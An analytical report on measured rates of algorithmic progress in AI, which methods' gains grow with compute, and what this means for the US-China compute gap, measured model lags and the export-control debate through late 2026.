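Algorithmic progress is the combined effect of all techniques that reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given quality. Published estimates of its speed range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things. There is evidence that some of the largest gains appear only when a developer trains at large scale.

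### Compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach it. If the old method takes 9e24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 3e24, the gain is 3. Some results in earlier sections are compute-equivalent gains under other names, such as the factor of about 7 by which Ant Group's MoE pilot beat a dense model.

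The developer can instead keep using 9e24 FLOP and get a better model, as good as the old method would have produced with 2.7e25 FLOP. That larger figure is the effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

This calculation assumes that the gain is 3 at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop that assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, f(C):

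the new method with C / f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP

If f is constant, the method helps small and large developers equally. If f rises with C, it helps the large ones more.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

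A later study holds a combined benchmark score fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted this line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Measuring k requires families of models that differ only in size, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

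That answer depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, because its k is lower and algorithms must therefore explain more of the improvement. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. The team also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got 9 a year.

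The highest estimates measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research group MIRI, uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median gain in compute efficiency was 16× a year, and a mean weighted by the author's judgement was 57×.

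| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Hypothetical model's $17 million bill a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error on standard texts | 3 | $5.6 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 | $2.8 million |
| MIRI, median | A level already reached by others | 16 | $1.1 million |
| MIRI, weighted mean | A level already reached by others | 57 | $0.3 million |

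Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

The figure of 57× still depends heavily on one level of the index, where six models released within seven months imply a gain of about 30,000× a year. Without that level, the weighted mean falls to about 25×. In the comments under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high estimate to two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both, which left the median at 16× and lowered the mean only to 44×. The critic conceded the point but added that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would inflate the measured gain. Overall, the author expects a gain of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

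Prices give a separate check on how fast algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT, finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, quotes the MIT figure without those two effects as a factor of about 3 a year, alongside a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

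In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the first two estimates, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His 2024 paper assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this is false and that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also notes that the estimates barely capture post-training, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. His best guess for all of training is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

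OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. This makes an efficiency gain of several times a year plausible, and Ho estimates it at 2 to 5 times. The evidence is good enough to rule out slow progress, but not to tell whether the gain is 3 or 10 times a year.

### Taking the gains apart

A yearly rate of improvement doesn't show which methods produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the progress from 2012 to 2023 by combining the gains from individual methods. They took the total gain, 22,000-fold, from the 2024 study.

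The first experiments were ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Each ablation changed one component and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
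| Newer activation function in the feed-forward networks (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying efficiency gains measured one at a time overstates the combined gain. The individual gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, implied that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. The measured figure was 7.9. This is probably because developers tune the other parts of a model to fit each component, so replacing one does more harm than not having it did in the original design.

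The team also included rough figures from other studies for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenisers (1.6x), which brought the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with compute

The team then looked for methods whose gains grow with scale. It trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four later improvements undone, and LSTMs, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. It fitted the scaling law, loss = floor + A / C^α, to each family of models, with a floor of 1.9.

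The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the gap between them stays small, but the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. To match a modern Transformer trained with C FLOP, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

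The second change that depends on scale is the "Chinchilla rebalancing", the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's. The team treated Hoffmann's law as correct and calculated how much compute following Kaplan's advice would waste. At 1.3e22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion training tokens, and correcting the balance brings a 3.7-fold gain. By the same formula, the gain would be about 29-fold at the 3.3e24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's main run. The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

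The shares below are based on gains extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023. Because gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including MoE | 2.6 | 12% |
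| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, tokenisers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

The paper gives an annual improvement of 2.1 times, which fits a 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. But it attributes most of that gain to changes made between 2017 and 2023, and the same total over those six years would be 3.9 times a year. The paper also quotes 2.8 times a year beside its 22,000-fold figure, which implies only 2.5 over 11 years.

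The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. When the team changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in these variants, so the split is more reliable than the total.

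The assumption that MoE gives a twofold gain at every scale is probably too low for recent models. In the Ant Group experiments, the saving was several times larger and grew with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues cover algorithms only up to 2023 and acknowledge that the gains from later MoE recipes may also depend on scale. If they do, more of recent progress depends on scale than a constant factor of 2 would suggest.

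The choice of baseline can also change the measured rate of progress. For example, the efficiency gain of a series of ever larger MoE Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale, but the gain of the same models over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. With an LSTM baseline, a developer can therefore record rapid "algorithmic progress" just by training larger models.

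The team estimates that at 1e16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give from hardware. But DeepSeek-V3's main run used about 250 times the 1.3e22 FLOP in the table, so it is well inside the range where the Transformer's advantage is large.

### Which methods work at small scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* similarly sorts methods into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the model is large. It takes rough estimates of each method's gains from the paper that introduced it, then tests several of the methods on two small models.

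| Method | Type | Gain from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shared keys and values) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
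| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

FlashAttention saves time, not FLOP. It cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

The tests offer only weak support for the classification. Both models were tiny and trained for only 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger one takes about 600,000. The two compute-dependent methods did less harm on the larger model but produced no gain on either. Together, the three methods classed as compute-independent gave a gain of 3.5 on the smaller model and 1.8 on the larger, so their benefit also depended on scale.

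Some results for the larger model also contradict the study's definition of gain. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps (3.42 against 3.54), so the gain should be above 1, but the study reports 0.96.

The studies agree that the Transformer helps more at larger scale but disagree about MoE, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classes as compute-dependent without testing it. The largest gains that paper cites from earlier work all come from compute-dependent methods, and it concludes that hardware controls would slow progress but not stop it.

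### Better data

Neither study tested the effect of better data, which may account for a large part of the progress. Ho points out that if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ by a factor of about a million, but their designs look too similar to explain a gap that large. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

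Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares model recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what it calls the naive reading of its results, most progress from 2019 to 2024 was "just better data engineering". Gundlach and colleagues cite a narrower range, with most older web datasets within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, though a tenfold gain is claimed for one newer dataset.

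Better data would also explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale alone. Whether gains from better data depend on scale is unknown. Synthetic data needs compute too, since a model has to generate it.

### Finding methods takes compute too

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said researchers usually try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and then run larger experiments on those that succeed.

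Small tests can make an algorithm look better or worse than it would at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". It is harder to notice when a small test makes a useful method look bad. Sparse attention looked harmful on a model with 50 million parameters, and a team with only enough compute for a model of that size might have abandoned it.

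In the 4-bit training experiments by Agrusa's team, the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, 1% of its 15 trillion, would cost roughly $170,000, so a hundred such tests would cost as much as the final run. The cost of testing helps explain why final runs account for only about a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

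Epoch AI argues that developers with more compute are likely to find more methods, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of compute can also push a developer to try risky ideas that save a lot of it, while a company planning a huge run has more to lose from a failed experiment. DeepSeek's compressed attention fits that pattern, but Epoch AI still expects developers with more compute to innovate faster.

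### Compute or researchers

Past inventions can't show whether compute or talent mattered more, because the same companies have the most of both. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs.

Economists' models of AI research don't settle it either. Their estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1, the value at which doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. Some models count only researchers, and others add the compute for experiments, but according to Ho, none counts growth in training compute as a source of progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, these models attribute to researchers gains that came from scaling up the Transformer.

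Adding researchers also has limits. In a July 2026 report on automated research, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results.

The evidence suggests that compute is the tighter limit on new model designs, because their largest gains and many of their failures appear at scale. The evidence is weaker for data, where careful selection by people may achieve a lot without larger runs. Ho leans towards compute but thinks that only experiments can settle the question, for example by observing how much progress slows when researchers have less compute. US export controls are close to such an experiment, but smuggled and rented chips make it hard to know how much compute Chinese researchers lacked.

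## Whether efficiency makes up for having fewer chips

An efficiency gain that both sides adopt doesn't change the ratio between their effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. If an American developer has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both start using a technique that triples efficiency, the ratio of their effective compute is:

(10 × 3) / (1 × 3) = 10

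Epoch AI asks whether each technique gives more help to the developer with fewer chips. Most of the techniques that made DeepSeek famous do not, because American developers use them too. Some techniques widen the gap because their gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that once both sides had switched from LSTMs to the Transformer, a tenfold lead in compute was worth about as much as a 24-fold lead would have been with LSTMs.

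The tenfold gap in compute is approximate and depends on which developers or countries are compared. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is a threefold gap, before counting the higher speed of the American chips or the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad. CSIS thinks the national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for a single developer to match the American leaders.

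### What followers and leaders gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of falling training costs with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h turns the money into FLOP, and f_a turns the FLOP into performance. Cheaper hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. This has two consequences:

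- The access effect: reaching a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys a better model, and this applies to the largest budgets too.

Both effects appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 in January 2025 with a fifth of that compute. A month later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored 142. DeepSeek had passed the old frontier with less compute, but a developer with more compute was still ahead. The lead was only three points, though, so compute was clearly not the only thing that mattered.

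Pilz and colleagues describe how a single ability, "Capability X", spreads across three groups of developers. The biggest spenders reach it first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals can afford it. By then the biggest spenders have far more advanced abilities. They lose this lead if performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up. In direct contests such as trading or litigation, however, a slight edge can win most of the reward.

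The model assumes that every developer gets new algorithms at the same time. Pilz and colleagues expect that in practice leaders will keep their advances secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek still publishes its methods in detail, so American developers can combine them with their own unpublished ones, while DeepSeek sees only part of what they do.

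### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

If the leader's effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, a gap in compute converts directly into a lag in time:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, because developers use five times as much physical compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. A tenfold gap then means a lag of:

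ln 10 / ln 15 = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

If distillation recovers a factor of 3, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the lag is about 5 months.

These inputs are illustrative. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the compute in the largest training runs about every six months since 2010, or fourfold growth a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress start at about threefold a year and go much higher. The table gives the lag in months for other values. A gap of 30 is roughly the ratio of OpenAI's R&D compute spending to that of the two Chinese companies Denain and Wu studied.

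| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 3.3 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (2 from compute, 3 from algorithms) | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| 15-fold (5 from compute, 3 from algorithms) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 40-fold (4 from compute, 10 from algorithms) | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Faster progress shortens the lag in months but does not change the gap in compute. A Chinese developer seven months behind in a fast year may therefore be further behind in ability than one seven months behind in a slow year.

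If the Chinese developer learns every new algorithm six months after its rivals, its effective compute is lower by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this adds only about two and a half months to the developer's lag, because better algorithms account for only part of that growth.

Unequal growth in chips matters more over time. If American developers increase their physical compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers only threefold, a tenfold gap becomes 17-fold after one year, and the lag grows from 10 months to 12.5.

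### Measured lags

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap. If the gap in physical compute is tenfold, Chinese developers have made up about a factor of two through distillation, faster copying, better engineering or chips that outsiders didn't count.

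DeepSeek estimated in its technical report, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that V4 trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months. The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the lag at about 8 months. CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

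The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested only cyber abilities, put GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed American models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These are the institute's figures, as extracted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the widest disagreement when it came out in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The independent blogger scaling01 calculated the lag on two indices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the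 US Frontier?* (2026) and got very different answers.

| Chinese model | Source and measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2023 | Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | UK AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 |
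| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the difference comes from who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on the questions. These are some of its results, in per cent:

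| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

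All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them. The gaps between them are large on the harder tests and the private ones.

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

probability of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

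CAISI's figure of 8 months deserves more weight than the 2 months that DeepSeek's benchmarks imply. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which is the better method, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek's written estimate of 3 to 6 months is also closer to CAISI's figure than 2 months is. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests.

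The lag also differs between kinds of task. K3 was strong in web design but weak in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its own choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes call these results preliminary and don't convert them into months of lag.

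The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in this area. That would make sense because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against cyberattacks, which leave fewer answers to copy. The institutes switched those safeguards off for their tests.

The choice of index matters for the same reason. As scaling01 points out, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 does well on both. The Epoch index weights benchmarks by difficulty and by how well they separate models. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

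Release dates make the measured lag noisy, because it grows every day until a new Chinese model comes out. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, slightly above OpenAI's o4-mini, released three months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same in November, nearly seven months after o4-mini's release.

All these figures measure the backward lag, which is how long ago the Americans had what the Chinese have now. The forward lag is how long the Chinese will take to reach the current American level, and it is longer if American compute is growing faster. With the unequal growth rates above, a tenfold gap gives a backward lag of 10 months and a forward lag of 12.6 months. By scaling01's trend lines, K3's backward lag was about 6 months, but Chinese models would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That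 forecast assumes that past trends continue.

Leading developers also use their best models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, so lags measured by release dates understate the lead. In July, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close to the frontier partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both came out in early September, so the July comparisons are out of date.

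### Inventing, copying and distilling

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could use it more efficiently than they do: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). It expects developers with more compute to invent better methods faster, and distillation to reduce the compute needed by less than tenfold, so copying is the remaining option.

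Copying clearly works to some extent. After Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the general outline of the design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used half the compute. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

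Epoch AI gives three reasons why copying is unlikely to close a tenfold gap:

- A follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would still need around three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in that time.
- Leaders can copy followers too, especially followers that publish their models.
- MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research.

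Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, though it says the evidence is limited and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. It expects China's lag to hold steady or grow over the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

This argument is strong on the ratio between the two sides, and the measured lags are consistent with it. It is weaker on the size of the gap because Epoch AI compares companies whose spending is known, and nobody outside DeepSeek or Moonshot knows how much compute they have.

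### The case against relying on chip controls

Critics of the controls make several separate arguments, and the effective-compute argument answers only some of them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers get around export controls, developers improve their algorithms instead of buying more chips, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which doesn't always require the largest model. It proposes combining three kinds of control instead, since getting around all of them would be much harder than getting around one. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, limit what users can ask powerful models and at what scale, and check who accesses those models through the cloud.

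Its main example is DeepSeek, which it says succeeded through better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineering advances are real, but it also had good chips, which weakens the example. It trained V3 on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, and V4's weights show signs of Blackwell chips.

The claim that restrictions prompt innovation has some support, since DeepSeek had slow links and limited memory and published methods that save a lot of compute. But American developers with plenty of chips also use mixture-of-experts designs, compressed experts and FP8 training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees V4's new attention design as a sign that Chinese developers are largely keeping pace with closed American companies, not overtaking them. He can't show this directly because those companies don't publish their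 designs.

Even if the controls make Chinese developers more inventive, the advantage lasts only until others copy the invention. At 15-fold growth a year, a technique that triples efficiency shortens the lag by about five months, but the lag returns to its earlier length when American developers adopt the technique. DeepSeek often publishes its methods, which lets others catch up sooner.

Domestic chips are a more lasting response to the controls. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, argues that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, and new factories must buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers to win approval. The group also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls have cut the market value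 of affected American suppliers by $158 billion, compared with $18 billion for the targeted Chinese companies.

China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, so its factories still depend heavily on foreign machines. Supporters of controls argue that Beijing would build its own chip industry anyway, because it sees doing so as a matter of national security. The available evidence does not establish how much of China's effort the controls caused.

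Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that tight controls make sense if a decisive breakthrough is near and requires the best chips, but that if scaling has stopped producing major gains, a lead in compute gives little advantage and the controls merely shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. This argument extends Pilz and colleagues' performance ceiling to the whole field, and its logic is sound.

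However, the premise looks much weaker now than when the article came out in February 2026, the same month as Opus 4.6. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means about 4.5 times the odds of solving a given task. Scaling may not be the only cause of that jump, but the leading developers' models are still improving.

Brookings also cites Z.ai's GLM-5 as a capable model that relies entirely on Chinese chips. The newest Z.ai model whose weights Will DePue could read matches Nvidia's Hopper chips. This casts some doubt on the claim, although Z.ai could have used different chips for different models.

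### When being second is good enough

The lag hardly matters for some purposes. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the more important contest is over adoption, and that cheap, open models can spread quickly if they are good enough. He says V4-Pro costs at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, and notes that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict between the United States and China.

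The access effect supports this view, because Chinese developers will eventually reach any fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then to spread, so the lag between the two is also the time available to prepare defences. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download its weights less than two weeks after announcing it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real targets would be harder.

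The two sides of the debate often have different uses in mind. A lag of a few months can matter a great deal in a direct contest between an attacker and a defender, but very little to a hospital choosing software.

### The case for controls

CSIS sees the purpose of the controls as raising the cost of staying in the competition, since it doesn't expect them to work as an embargo. It thinks China can already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs it considered, by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips. By 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips, and CSIS expects these mixed clusters to fail at that scale.

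Chinese runs so far have been much smaller than that. DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. CSIS also expects China to look for algorithms that need much less compute, which could make the controls less relevant. A breakthrough that Chinese developers kept secret would help them far more than the methods they have published.

McGuire thinks the controls helped produce the seven-month lead and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. Under the lag formula, 15-fold annual growth means that a one-year lead requires a 15-fold gap in effective compute and a two-year lead requires a 225-fold gap. If Chinese compute stopped growing while American compute kept growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gap would reach 225-fold after about two years. Looser limits would take longer to widen the gap that far, and any gain from distillation would also have to disappear.

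The measured lags can't show that the controls caused the lead. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls of October 2022, so it has no data from before the controls for comparison. A steady lag of seven months could mean that the controls stopped Chinese developers from catching up, or that they made little difference.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

Chinese developers' own expectations are the clearest evidence that efficiency hasn't replaced chips. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. After K3 in July 2026, its next major model would then come in mid-2027 or later.

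Longer gaps between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as good as planned. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The slower schedule adds three months to the average lag, and up to six months just before a release.

The November rule will affect some Chinese developers more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to have a visible effect first, because they affect the post-training of smaller updates. He expects limits on compute mainly to delay the large pre-training runs behind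 flagship models. He also expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, and the move to domestic chips to make China less vulnerable in the long run. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

Since mid-November 2026, DeepSeek has limited its chatbot, including the length of the documents it will read, to free computing power for training, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after K3 came out and apologised in October for limiting usage. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of a shortage of computing power.

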